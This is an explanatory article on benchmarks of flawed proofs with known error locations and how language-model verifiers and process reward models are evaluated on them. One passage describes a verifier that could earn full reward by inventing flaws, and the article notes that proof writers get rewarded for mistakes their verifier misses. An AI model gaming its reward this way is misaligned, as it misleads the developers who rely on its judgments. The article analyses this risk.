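# Benchmarks of flawed proofs with known error locations

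## What is a flawed proof with a known error location?

A flawed proof with a known error location is a written mathematical argument that contains a mistake, paired with a label that marks where the mistake is. The label usually points to a numbered step, the smallest part of the proof that gets its own label. Researchers collect these proofs into fixed test sets, called benchmarks, to evaluate verifiers. A verifier is any system that judges whether a proof, or each part of it, is correct. Most verifiers in this literature are language models that read proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

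Verifiers need testing because people have begun to rely on them. Language models now write proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and within a day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 more. These counts cover only what readers found in the first days, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate. About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every inference, according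 to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A person or an automated verifier has to check the rest by reading the prose.

Verifiers also supply the reward when developers train models to write proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof writer by reinforcement learning, using a verifier's score for each proof as the reward. If the verifier overlooks a kind of mistake, training rewards proofs that contain it. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that training produces far more solutions than human experts could audit.

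### A worked example

Take the claim that the product of four consecutive integers is always divisible by 24. Here is a correct proof in four steps.

1. Two of the four integers are even.
2. One of those two is a multiple of 4, so the product is a multiple of 8.
3. One of the four integers is a multiple of 3.
4. 8 and 3 are coprime (they share no divisor greater than 1), so 24 divides the product.

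Three altered versions, A, B and C, keep steps 1 and 3 as they stand and change one or both of the others.

| Version | Step 2 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | One of those two is a multiple of 4, so the product is a multiple of 16. | 16 and 3 are coprime, so 48 divides the product, and therefore 24 does too. |
| B | Unchanged | The product is a multiple of 4 and of 6, so it is a multiple of 24. |
| C | The product is a multiple of 8. | Unchanged |

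In version A, step 2 is false because 1·2·3·4 = 24, which is not divisible by 16. The reasoning in step 4 is valid, since any number divisible by both 16 and 3 is divisible by 48, but it relies on the false result of step 2, and its own result is also false, although the proof's final conclusion is true. A step that follows validly from an earlier wrong result is a carried-forward error.

Benchmark makers disagree about whether step 4 of version A is wrong. Pandit and colleagues mark every step that derives from a mistake as incorrect, so step 4 would fail, while step 3, which doesn't use step 2, would pass. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, regard the status of later steps as debatable and ask only for the earliest error. Under both rules, step 2 is the first error, meaning the earliest step that is wrong or insufficiently justified under the benchmark's rules. That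 agreement is a good reason to use the first error as the target. *FaithSieve* (2026) defines the first error slightly differently, as the earliest step that makes the proof mathematically unreliable, and credits an older benchmark, BIG-Bench Mistake, with first using the search for it as a test.

Everything version B says about the product is true, since the product is a multiple of 4, of 6 and of 24. The error is in the word "so", because a multiple of both 4 and 6 need not be a multiple of 24, as 12 shows. A verifier that tested version B's claims on a thousand sets of four consecutive integers would find no counterexample. To catch the error, it has to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Invalid arguments for true conclusions are common outside toy examples too. In ProcessBench, annotators found an error in 51.8% of the solutions that reached the correct final answer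 to a problem from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

Version C has a gap, which is a true claim without the justification that the grading standard requires. The missing reason is short (of two successive even numbers, one is a multiple of 4), and many readers would supply it without noticing, so whether version C is flawed depends on the standard. Two recent benchmarks in theoretical computer science have very different standards. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) instructs its verifier to reject a proof if there is any gap, even a "minor" concern, in a load-bearing step. That verifier should reject version C, because the gap is in step 2 and step 4 relies on that step. The verifier in *TCS-BENCH* (2026) tolerates the trivial omissions that are common in academic papers and rejects only critical gaps and errors, so it could reasonably accept version C. Shao and colleagues have a middle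 grade for such cases. They give 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, compared with 1 for a complete and rigorous proof and 0 for a fatal error or critical gap.

Differing standards can account for nearly all the valid proofs that a verifier rejects. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 proofs that experts had accepted as valid but GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, had rejected. In 94 of these false alarms, the model was too strict and treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as substantive errors. A benchmark that includes proofs like version C therefore has to state its rule for gaps. Otherwise, a mathematically capable verifier may score low because it applies a different rule.

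Kong and colleagues also caution that labeling only the first error can miss the one that invalidates the argument, because proofs by language models often contain a small slip before it. Their annotators therefore read to the end and separate fatal errors, which invalidate the global argument, from recoverable ones, which a minor correction would fix. The two are not always easy to tell apart. In Version A, step 2 is plainly false, yet replacing 16 with 8 and 48 with 24 repairs the whole proof.

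### From a verdict to a location

Suppose a verifier rejects version A and explains that step 3 is wrong because four consecutive integers need not include a multiple of 3. The verdict is right but the explanation is false, and a test that scores only verdicts would count this as a success. Lucky guesses would also succeed more often on such a test. If half the proofs are flawed, a coin toss gets half the verdicts right. When the verifier must also locate the error, a four-step proof has five possible answers (one of the steps, or "no error"), so a random pick is right one time in five.

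Shao and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained their verifier by rewarding it for matching the scores that experts gave to proofs. They recognised that it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof while inventing the flaw, so they added a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. With the meta-verifier's feedback in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy of its scores stayed the same, so a test of scores alone would not have shown any change. The meta-verifier itself supplied the quality ratings, so the size of the gain deserves some caution.

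Kong and colleagues tested eleven models on 888 model-written proofs. They first counted how often each model rejected an invalid proof, then counted only the rejections where the model's reasons and its location of the error also agreed with the experts' notes. The average rate fell by 12.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. A language model made these comparisons, but it had access to the experts' notes and agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

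Hard2Verify reports similar evidence. On a scale from 0 to 100 that balances performance on correct and incorrect solutions, GPT-5 scored 89.5 at judging whole solutions and 69.7 at naming the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped further, from 85.5 to 52.5. Some of the drop may come from the set-up, since Pandit and colleagues derived the verdict on a whole solution from the model's separate judgments of its steps but asked for the first error directly. Naming the first error is also more demanding, because a verifier can correctly judge that a solution is flawed while being wrong about which step fails.

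A location is also more useful to the person who wrote the proof. In user studies of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that uses Lean to help check ordinary-language proofs, experts reviewed 137 proofs and found at least one wrong step in 57 of them. They counted 117 wrong steps and 1,038 correct ones in total, or about two wrong steps per faulty proof. From the verdict "incorrect" alone, the writer cannot tell which steps are wrong.

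A language model can reject a proof because it resembles proofs that tend to fail, without finding the error. Only asking for the error's location distinguishes this from careful reading. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) say in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that, without an answer key, determining whether a solution is correct is equivalent to identifying its first mistake. That is true of a careful reader, who calls a proof wrong only after finding what is wrong with it.

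### Process reward models and critic models

A process reward model (PRM), one of two kinds of verifier that appear throughout this literature, is trained to score each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues trained one on PRM800K, their collection of about 800,000 human judgments of single steps in solutions to competition-style problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a step that is technically valid but subtly misleading. The model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities.

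Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of version A the scores 0.99, 0.30, 0.98 and 0.60. Their product is about 0.17, low enough to reject the proof. To locate the error, the tester sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and takes the first step that scores below it, here step 2. The score comes with no explanation, so the tester can't tell whether the 16 or something else in the sentence lowered it. Pandit and colleagues also note that PRMs often estimate whether a step could still lead to the correct final answer, rather than whether the step is true. The difference matters for version A, which reaches the correct answer through a false step.

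A critic model is a general language model prompted to find errors in a solution. It needs no special training. The prompt asks for the number of the first faulty step, or a signal that there is none, and the model can write out its reasons before it answers. Those reasons allow a stricter test, like the one Kong and colleagues ran, which gives no credit for the right step number if the explanation is wrong.

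### Where the label comes from

The label that identifies the failing step can come from construction or annotation. In construction, the benchmark's maker deliberately puts a mistake into a correct proof, by hand or with a rule or language model, and records its location. This mistake is called a planted error. All three altered versions above were made this way, though the change in C plants an error only under a strict standard. In annotation, people read an unaltered proof and mark the step that fails. They find a natural error, which the proof's author, human or model, made while trying to write a correct proof.

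When a flawed proof is constructed by editing a correct one, the label is right only if the original really was correct and the edit broke it at the recorded place. Construction seems safer because the maker knows what changed, but that knowledge doesn't guarantee either condition. Suppose someone edits step 2 of the correct proof to read "so the product is a multiple of 4" and records an error at step 2. The new sentence is true and follows from what precedes it. The proof now fails at step 4, which relies on a factor of 8 that no earlier step has established. The label is therefore wrong, and a verifier that correctly answers "step 4" would lose the point.

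Large benchmarks run this risk on thousands of items. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to make the edits, and volunteers who inspected a tenth of the items judged a little over 92% of the modifications correct. The originals came from PRM800K, where human labellers had judged every step correct, so even a label by construction can depend on an earlier human judgement.

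The accuracy of the labels depends on the annotators. A label comes too late in the proof if the annotator overlooks a mistake, and too early if they object to a sound step. An annotator in a hurry might accept version B because everything it states about the product is true. Careful reading takes a long time. Hard2Verify required more than 500 hours of human work for 200 solutions, or more than two and a half hours each. *ProcessBench* warns that some of its error locations may still be inaccurate, particularly for olympiad-level problems.

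In research mathematics, error annotations can come from referee reports. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses reports on a set of AI-written proofs, each refereed by two or three mathematicians, and merges their overlapping complaints into 24 distinct errors in 16 proofs. Each label consists of a verbatim passage and a description of the defect, instead of a step number. This format suits long arguments that haven't been divided into steps, but someone must judge whether a verifier has found the same defect as the referee.

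The choice between the two methods also affects which mistakes end up in the test. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, favour planting errors because it lets them set the type and severity of each one. They argue that a collection of model-written proofs contains whatever mistakes the models made and needs costly experts to grade it. They altered reference solutions from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad so that each change matched a deduction in the marking scheme. Pandit and colleagues chose not to edit any solution because, they argue, verifiers in use will face the mistakes models make unprompted, and planted mistakes may not resemble those.

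## How are errors planted in correct informal proofs?

An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose rather than a formal language such as Lean. To plant an error, a benchmark maker changes part of a correct proof and records which part now fails.

### The procedure on a four-step proof

The maker first chooses a trusted proof, usually from published collections of theorems, reference solutions to competition problems, or solutions that human labellers have already checked step by step. The previous section's proof that 24 divides the product of four consecutive integers is short enough for anyone to check in a minute, but for a long proof, the maker usually relies on someone else's check. Well-known proofs have a drawback, because a language model that saw the original in training may identify the changed line from memory, without following the argument.

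The maker then decides where the error goes and what kind it is. Choosing the step at random spreads errors evenly over the proof, while choosing it deliberately can put them at steps that the rest of the argument depends on. Of the altered versions in the previous section, A has a false statement at step 2, B has an invalid inference at step 4, and C has a missing reason at step 2. A maker can also keep the proof and change the claim. Removing the word "consecutive" from the claim makes step 1 false, because the numbers could then be 1, 3, 5 and 7, none of which is even.

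A person, a mechanical rule or a language model makes the edit. A rule that raises one number in the chosen step by 1 would change "a multiple of 3" in step 3 to "a multiple of 4". The step would still be true, because any four consecutive integers include a multiple of 4. A person who thought about the result would instead choose "a multiple of 5", which makes the step false for 1, 2, 3 and 4.

After that edit, step 4 still uses a factor of 3 that no earlier step provides, so a verifier could notice the mismatch without knowing whether the claim about 5 is true. The maker can remove the mismatch by rewriting step 4 as "8 and 5 are coprime, so 40 divides the product", but then the proof no longer ends with the claim it set out to prove, and a verifier could reject it by comparing the two. Version A avoids both problems, which few errors do, because its rewritten step 4 follows from the false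 step 2 and still reaches the original claim.

Filtering then removes edits that changed nothing, broke the format or gave the error away. If a language model had rewritten step 2 to say that the product is "incorrectly" a multiple of 16, a verifier could have found the error from that word alone. People then audit some or all of the remaining items. A complete audit would establish that the original proof was correct, that the recorded step is wrong and that no earlier step is wrong.

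Finally, the maker records the error's location. For version A, the record could be step 2 alone, steps 2 and 4 together, or the altered sentence. Some makers record only the grade that the damaged proof deserves instead of a location.

### Changing a single line

The simplest method changes one line of a proof and leaves the rest unchanged. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, did this to proofs from NaturalProofs, a collection of real mathematical proofs. They sampled short, medium and long proofs and picked one line from each at random. They then prompted a language model to make the line "incorrect but still mathematically sensible" by changing a single property or relation, while keeping the numbering, labels and spacing the same. Sample edits replace "closed interval" with "open interval", "irrational" with "rational", *n* =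 *m* with *n* > *m*, a plus sign with a minus sign, and *x*² with *x*³.

Verifiers then read the whole altered proof, judged whether it was correct and, if not, named the faulty line. Their accuracy dropped sharply as proofs got longer. Rameshkumar and colleagues compare this drop with their synthetic reasoning problems, where accuracy also collapses beyond a certain depth.

The drop in accuracy on longer proofs may have other causes. When the same experimenters gave verifiers the unaltered proofs, for which the right answer was "no error", accuracy also fell with length. They suggest that noise in the collection or mistaken error reports could be responsible, and conclude that their edits are not the only reason for the drop. Longer proofs have more lines that a verifier could wrongly flag or that could have contained flaws before editing. Guessing the error's location also works less well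 because there are more lines to choose from. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the decline comes from failing to find the planted error.

These edits may not always produce an error. For example, changing "closed" to "open" makes "2*x* has a maximum on the closed interval from 0 to 1" false, because 2*x* gets arbitrarily close to 2 on the open interval without reaching it. But the same change leaves "2*x* is increasing on the closed interval from 0 to 1" true. If the model follows the instruction to make the line incorrect, it should avoid edits that leave the line true.

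When a model edits an assumption, the error may appear on a later line instead of the edited one. The usual proof that √2 is irrational begins by supposing that it is rational. If a model changes "rational" to "irrational" there, the line is still a legitimate assumption, and the proof fails only at the later line that writes √2 as a fraction. The published prompt describes its input as one proof line, so the editing model apparently lacked the surrounding proof it needed to detect this. Rameshkumar and colleagues call the collection noisy and do not report how many edits produced an error at the chosen line.

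### Rewriting a solution around the error

For PRMBench, Song and colleagues let the editing model, GPT-4o, change much more. It could alter steps, add new ones or change the problem. For each edit, it received a problem, its answer, a correct solution from PRM800K and a description of one type of error. It returned the new solution, separate lists of the steps it had modified and the steps that contained errors, and an explanation. The error locations therefore come from GPT-4o, not from a comparison of the original and edited solutions.

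The benchmark has 6,216 items. On average, a solution has 13.4 steps, 2.1 of which count as wrong, and the first wrong step is near step 8. Many of the problems ask for a calculation rather than a proof. In one published sample, a scoop of gelato costs 1,200 lire in Italy or $1.50 in the United States, and the solver has to convert 1,000,000 lire into dollars. The correct solution gets $1,250. The altered solution adds a step with a 10% transaction fee that isn't in the problem, and the later steps include the fee and get $1,375.

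A sample closer to a real proof concerns the mean value theorem. For a differentiable real-valued function, the theorem guarantees a point in any interval where the instantaneous rate of change equals the average rate over the interval. The problem is to prove that the same holds for a function with three components. This is false in general because each component may need a different point, and the original solution gives a counterexample. In the altered solution, step 3 asserts that the theorem extends to such functions, and the remaining steps derive the false claim from it. The algebra is correct, so a verifier can find the error only by identifying the theorem in step 3 as false.

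Song and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each error type and added a small group of correct solutions.

| Category | What the solution contains | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Unnecessary steps that leave the result unaffected | 758 |
| Circular logic | Reasoning that returns to an earlier step | 758 |
| Counterfactual | A statement that contradicts established facts | 757 |
| Step contradiction | Two steps that conflict with each other | 758 |
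| Domain inconsistency | A rule that is valid elsewhere but not here | 757 |
| Confident hallucination | A false statement in an overconfident tone | 757 |
| Missing condition | Reasoning that ignores a necessary condition | 756 |
| Deception | A plausible statement with a subtle inaccuracy | 750 |
| Multiple solutions | A different correct solution, with no error | 165 |

About 12% of PRMBench consists of solutions with added redundancy, which is not a mathematical error. In the published sample, the altered solution repeats a division and checks a multiplication, both correctly. A mathematician asked for the first wrong step in such a solution would find none. Song and colleagues therefore ask verifiers for two scores per step, one for validity and one for redundancy. Tests of error finding in proofs that use PRMBench should exclude the redundancy items. Circular logic is harder to classify.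 Song and colleagues define it as a form of redundancy, but their sample assumes the answer and then "confirms" it, which is a real flaw in a proof.

The type of error is also linked to its position. Confident hallucinations first appear at step 11.4 on average, in solutions of about 14 steps, and circular logic at step 4.9, in solutions of about 10. A verifier could therefore do better than chance by learning where GPT-4o tends to put each type of error. Choosing the step at random, as Rameshkumar and colleagues did, would prevent this pattern.

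Song and colleagues discarded outputs that broke their formatting rules, but this filter left some giveaways in place. In their sample of a step contradiction, the altered solution replaces *x*² with *x* − 1 where the problem implies *x* + 1. That step begins with the word "Incorrectly", so a verifier could flag it without checking the algebra.

The five volunteers who audited a tenth of the items each had a bachelor's degree or equivalent. They answered two yes-or-no questions about each item. The first was whether the modification was reasonable, meaning that somebody might write such a solution and that it was wrong in the way its category required. The pass rate of over 92% is for this question. The second was whether the altered solution really differed from the original, and over 98% passed. If the audited tenth is typical, nearly 500 items in the full benchmark would fail the first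 question. Some of those may contain a real error of the wrong type, or one that nobody would plausibly make, so the number with no error at all is probably smaller.

The volunteers' instructions did not include checking the list of wrong steps. A solution with an error at step 9 but labeled at step 7 could therefore pass both questions. The 92% figure is evidence that most of the edits worked, but it doesn't measure how often PRMBench gives the right location.

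### Planting errors to lose marks

Ospanov and colleagues built Trojan-Bench around how many marks olympiad graders deduct for an error. Its human-made part consists of 48 damaged solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each one, they drew a target grade between 0 and 7, found the parts of the reference solution that earned the marks they wanted to remove, and introduced errors there. An error in a fundamental part could lose marks elsewhere too. For example, the first problem concerns the digits of a number in base 2*n*, and a solution that mishandles the base also loses credit for the steps that rely on it.

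Suppose the four-step proof has a marking scheme with three marks for the factor of 8, two for the factor of 3 and two for combining them. A maker who wants a solution worth four marks would damage step 2, perhaps by writing 16 as in version A. A strict grader would take off all three marks for the factor of 8. A lenient grader might take off only one, because changing two numbers repairs the proof. Both would find the error in the same place but label the solution with different scores.

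Trojan-Bench has no step labels. Each human-made item comes with a grade and a written justification, but the datasheet lists the grade as the only label. Readers may be able to infer the error's location from the justification, but the published scoring compares only grades, so a verifier that deducts the right number of marks for an imaginary flaw gets full credit. Someone would still need to mark the failing steps in the 48 items before they could be used to test error location.

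The grades are less certain than the planting procedure suggests. Two annotators graded the human-made set independently. Their grades matched on 58% of the solutions, were within one point on 85%, and were within two points on 94%. Ospanov and colleagues also report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76 for the annotators, higher than for any verifier in the study. This coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap.

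#### The automated version

Writing such errors by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues also automated the process with a pipeline called TROJAN, which used Claude Opus 4.6. The model received a problem, its reference solution, the marking scheme, one human-made example and a target mark for each part of the scheme. It could closely paraphrase the reference solution for parts meant to keep full marks. For the other parts, it inserted an error that matched the intended deduction.

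The same model then criticised the result under a different prompt. It identified the mistaken passages, judged whether they matched the target marks, suggested revisions and applied them. The loop ended when the model accepted the solution in two consecutive rounds, or after five rounds.

Repeated criticism seems to help, although the evidence is thin. To choose the settings, experts graded ten solutions from each of 13 combinations. Agreement between the target grades and the experts' grades rose from 0.58 with a single round of criticism to 0.88 with the chosen settings, but was no higher than 0.74 when the loop could run for nine rounds. With ten solutions per combination, a few grades can shift the coefficient a lot, and the best of 13 results is likely to be an overestimate. In a separate audit of 50 solutions, agreement for the chosen settings was 0.78.

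Two experts graded each solution in that audit. The target grade matched the expert grade exactly for 67% of solutions, was within one point for 83% and within two for 90%. The experts gave identical grades only 51% of the time, but they never differed by more than one point. The target grade was more than one point off for about 17% of solutions, and ordinary variation between graders doesn't explain gaps that large. More likely, the planted error did more or less damage than the model intended, or the model made a mistake elsewhere. The sample is small, so 17% is only eight or nine solutions.

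#### Human-planted and model-planted sets

Ospanov and colleagues then compared verifiers on the 48 human-made solutions and on 48 model-made ones from the same olympiad. On the human-made set, the verifiers' agreement with the labels was 0.07 lower on average, and their typical grading error was 0.12 points larger. The researchers conclude that the human-made set is harder, but the difference is small and may partly reflect the labels, since a language model graded one set and people graded the other.

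The verifiers' results on the two sets had a correlation of 0.89, with one clear exception, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking, which did much worse on the model-made set. For a rough comparison of verifiers on these six problems, the model-made set could mostly replace the human-made one. This is useful because the pipeline can produce many damaged solutions from a single problem by targeting different marks in the marking scheme. However, it needs a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem, and most research mathematics has neither.

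### Breaking a claim in a research paper

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted errors in whole research papers. They took papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning and had a language model modify passages so that one of the paper's key claims no longer held. They also filtered out trivial and superficial edits. The benchmark contains 713 paper-error pairs, 448 with errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 265 by GPT-5. An earlier hand-made set by Liu and Shah, which *FLAWS* discusses, has 13 papers.

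FLAWS records the location of an error as a passage of text, because a paper has no numbered steps. A verifier returns a ranked list of suspicious passages and succeeds if one of them contains the planted error. GPT-5, the best of five models, found the error in 19.2% of cases with three guesses and in 39.1% with ten. Many of the papers are experimental, so these figures describe error finding in science generally and can't substitute for results on proofs.

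Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers because a verifier would lose credit for correctly reporting a mistake that was already in the original. They also limited the choice to papers first posted after January 2025, because a model that had seen the original might recognise the change.

Peer review reduces the first risk but doesn't remove it. Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors, and a long paper has far more places where a flaw could go unnoticed than a four-step proof. Allowing ten guesses helps because a verifier that reports a flaw already in the paper still has nine chances to name the planted one.

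### How the recorded location can be wrong

Planting can yield a wrong label in at least four ways, all of which the four-step proof can illustrate.

| Change to the proof | Recorded location | What a careful reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 becomes "One of the first three integers is a multiple of 3." | Step 3 | No error, since any three consecutive integers include a multiple of 3 |
| Step 3 becomes "One of the four integers is a multiple of 5", in a proof whose step 2 already had 16 in place of 8. | Step 3 | A first error at step 2 |
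| Step 1 becomes "Two of the four integers are odd." | Step 1 | A true step 1 and a first error at step 2, since an odd number is never a multiple of 4 |
| Step 2 claims a factor of 16, and a new step adds "This fails for 1·2·3·4, but 8 always divides the product." | Step 2 | An error that the proof goes on to correct |

When an edit is harmless, as in the first row, the benchmark penalises a verifier for accepting a correct proof. The closest estimate of how often this happens comes from PRMBench's audit, in which fewer than 8% of edits failed for any reason. A benchmark maker can lower the rate by checking every item rather than a sample, but planting errors then saves much less work.

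The harm done by a flaw in the original depends on where it is. A flaw before the planted error, as in the second row, makes the recorded first error wrong, while a later flaw affects only benchmarks that label every step. Human labellers had approved every step of the solutions behind PRMBench, so early flaws are less likely there. The test on unaltered NaturalProofs proofs could have been used to count such flaws if someone had read the errors that verifiers reported and decided which were real.

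The main danger of a single-line edit is that it may break the proof at a step other than the edited one, so a benchmark maker has to read the whole proof after each edit to find where it breaks. Trojan-Bench records no steps, so it can't have mislabeled error locations, but misjudging what an edit breaks still produces a wrong grade. The 17% of audited solutions with grades more than one point off may include such cases.

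In one published PRMBench item, the first false equation comes four steps after the solution turns to an unsuitable formula, and a later step still gives the right answer. The problem is to compute a product of four terms of the form 1 + cos θ, and the correct solution reduces it to sin²(π/8)·sin²(3π/8), which equals 1/8. The altered version turns in step 8 to the formula for the sum of two sines, although the problem needs a product. Steps 9 to 11 state and apply that formula correctly. The first false equation is in step 12, which replaces sin(π/4)·cos(π/8) with 1·(√2/2). Step 14 is a correct remark that none of this helps with the product. Step 15 returns to the product and gives the right answer without deriving it.

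PRMBench labels every step from 8 to 15 of one item as wrong, but the attached explanation places the error in steps 8 to 13. The first error is at step 8 if choosing a useless method counts as an error, and at step 12 if only false or unsupported statements count. Steps 9, 10, 11 and 14 are true under either reading, so they don't fit the definition of the item's error category, which requires a statement that contradicts established facts.

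Changing the labels on those four steps would reverse the ranking of two verifiers on this solution. Song and colleagues report the scores that several models gave to each step. Measured against the published labels, GPT-4o judged 15 of the 16 steps correctly and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking judged 10. If the four true steps were labelled correct, GPT-4o would have 11 right and Gemini would have 12. A verifier can therefore lose points for recognising a true statement, though one item can't show how often this happens across the benchmark.

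GPT-4o may also have had an advantage in Song and colleagues' evaluation, because it produced the altered solutions and their labels. A model is likely to apply the same criteria for errors when it is tested as when it made the labels. Ospanov and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.6 out of their evaluation for a similar reason, citing research on models that favour their own output.

Some questionable labels may come from GPT-4o's instructions. The prompt for redundancy includes a worked example based on the gelato problem, which lists steps 4, 7 and 8 as errors. Steps 4 and 7 do repeat earlier calculations, but step 8, "That's the final answer", is unchanged from the original solution, and the example's explanation doesn't mention it. A model that imitated this example would mark a step or two beyond the real error. The volunteers could have detected this habit by reading each solution without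 its label and writing down the first wrong step.

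## Can a proof checker confirm that a planted error is real?

A proof checker can confirm that the original proof was correct and that the edit broke it if both versions are written in a formal language. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every inference follows its rules, so a benchmark maker can run it on both versions and keep the pair only if Lean accepts the original and rejects the altered one. A person has to check both versions of a proof written in ordinary prose.

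*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example using the theorem that if *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then *a* < *c*. The correct proof applies the library fact that "less than" is transitive to the two assumptions in that order. The altered proof lists them in the opposite order. Lean rejects it with a "type mismatch" error, which means an object is of the wrong kind, so nobody has to judge whether the edit broke the proof.

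### Pairs of accepted and rejected proofs

FormalRewardBench consists of 250 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem. The problems come from miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems stated in Lean, and the correct proofs come from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote or adapted the incorrect answers using five strategies, with 50 pairs for each. The last two columns below show how often Claude Opus 4.5 and CompassJudger-14B, a smaller model trained to compare answers, picked the correct proof when used as verifiers.

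| Strategy | Starting material | Incorrect answer | Opus 4.5 | CompassJudger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal variation | A correct proof | The same proof with one small change | 46% | 28% |
| Natural-language justification | A failed proof by a proving model | The same proof with comments defending it | 52% | 34% |
| Python injection | The problem | Python code instead of a Lean proof | 72% | 100% |
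| Forced mistake | The theorem | A new proof with a typical error, such as a wrong lemma | 50% | 12% |
| Verbose proof | The theorem | A long, elaborate proof that fails | 60% | 2% |

Only the minimal variations are made by adding an error to a correct proof. In the justification pairs, the error is a proving model's own natural mistake, and Claude added only the comments. The verbose proofs may also contain natural errors. They are apparently Claude's own failed attempts, since the published prompt has instructions to write a long, complex proof but none to include a mistake.

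For each theorem and strategy, Claude produced three candidates, which went through three filters. First, the proof had to parse, meaning Lean could read it as grammatical code. Second, Lean had to reject it. Third, a filter on the error messages discarded trivial failures, such as "unexpected token", and kept substantive ones, such as a type mismatch. The Python answers skipped the two Lean tests because Python code doesn't parse as Lean.

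Ulusan and colleagues also inspected ten pairs per strategy by hand. They checked whether the incorrect answers looked plausible, whether finding the errors took real understanding, and whether models make errors of this kind. They don't report how many pairs passed, and they caution that some of the pairs they didn't inspect may contain unintended artefacts.

The verifiers took two tests. In the first, they scored each proof separately and passed if the correct proof got the higher score. In the second, whose results are in the table, they compared the two proofs directly and passed if they picked the correct one in both orders of presentation. Random picks would pass the second test a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on both, with 70.1% on the first and 59.8% on the second. Its five figures in the table average 56%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The strongest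 models in the study date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Models that specialise in writing Lean proofs did badly, scoring at most 24.4% on comparisons. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B picked the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it was mostly choosing by position. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that these models see only correct proofs in training and never learn to recognise errors. Some models may also have failed to follow the instructions. Gödel-Prover-V2-8B was right 10.8% of the time in one order and 4.8% in the other, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer.

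The Python pairs inflate some scores because a verifier can spot the wrong programming language without doing any mathematics. CompassJudger-14B scores 35.2% overall but 19% without those pairs, which is below the rate for random picks.

Lean can already identify which proof in a pair is correct, so a verifier that only does the same adds little. Ulusan and colleagues want verifiers that can give partial credit during training to a proof that fails only at the end. Pairs of correct and incorrect proofs don't test that ability. The benchmark also doesn't require verifiers to locate the error, though for the 50 minimal variations, someone could find the edit by comparing the two texts.

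### Bugs in proofs about programs

Proof checkers for software can locate an error more precisely. Verus checks proofs about programs written in Rust. Many of these proofs depend on loop invariants, statements that must hold before a loop starts and after every pass through it. For example, a program might add up the numbers from 1 to *n*, with *i* counting the passes. Its proof can use two invariants, that the running total equals *i*(*i* + 1)/2 and that *i* ≤ *n*. When the loop ends, *i* has reached *n*, so the total is *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

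In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in such invariants to build a test set called InvariantInjectBench. They had a language model damage each of 142 verified programs in three ways: making an invariant too strong, making one too weak, and removing one. This gave 426 altered proofs. An altered proof stayed in the set only if it met three conditions.

- Verus reported a failed proof, rather than code that doesn't compile.
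- At least one error was of the expected kind. An invariant that is too strong should fail before the loop starts, while a weakened or missing one should leave some invariant that a pass through the loop doesn't preserve.
- The altered proof differed from the original in exactly one invariant.

Only 187 of the 426 met all three conditions. Yang and colleagues don't say how many of the other 239 failed each one, so the 239 can't be taken as a count of harmless edits. Some edits probably were harmless, because elsewhere in the study the researchers had to prune redundant invariants from verified proofs, and removing such invariants changes nothing.

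Other discarded edits may have been real bugs. In the summing program, changing *i* ≤ *n* to *i* < *n* causes the expected failure, because the invariant is false before the loop starts when *n* is 0. Removing *i* ≤ *n* is also a real bug, because the invariant no longer rules out *i* being greater than *n* when the loop ends. But every pass still preserves the formula for the total, so the failure appears at the final result instead of in the loop, and the second condition would exclude this edit.

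Verus provides strong evidence that the planted errors in the remaining 187 proofs are real. It accepts each original proof and rejects the altered version. The two differ in one invariant, so restoring that invariant is certain to repair the proof, though adding a different one could also work. Yang and colleagues used the set to test their repair system, which fixed 106 of the 187 proofs in a single attempt.

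### Mistakes in the translated statement

A checker can't verify that a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If someone translates the claim about four consecutive integers into Lean and writes 12 instead of 24, the translated statement is still true, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it without indicating that the original claim was stronger.

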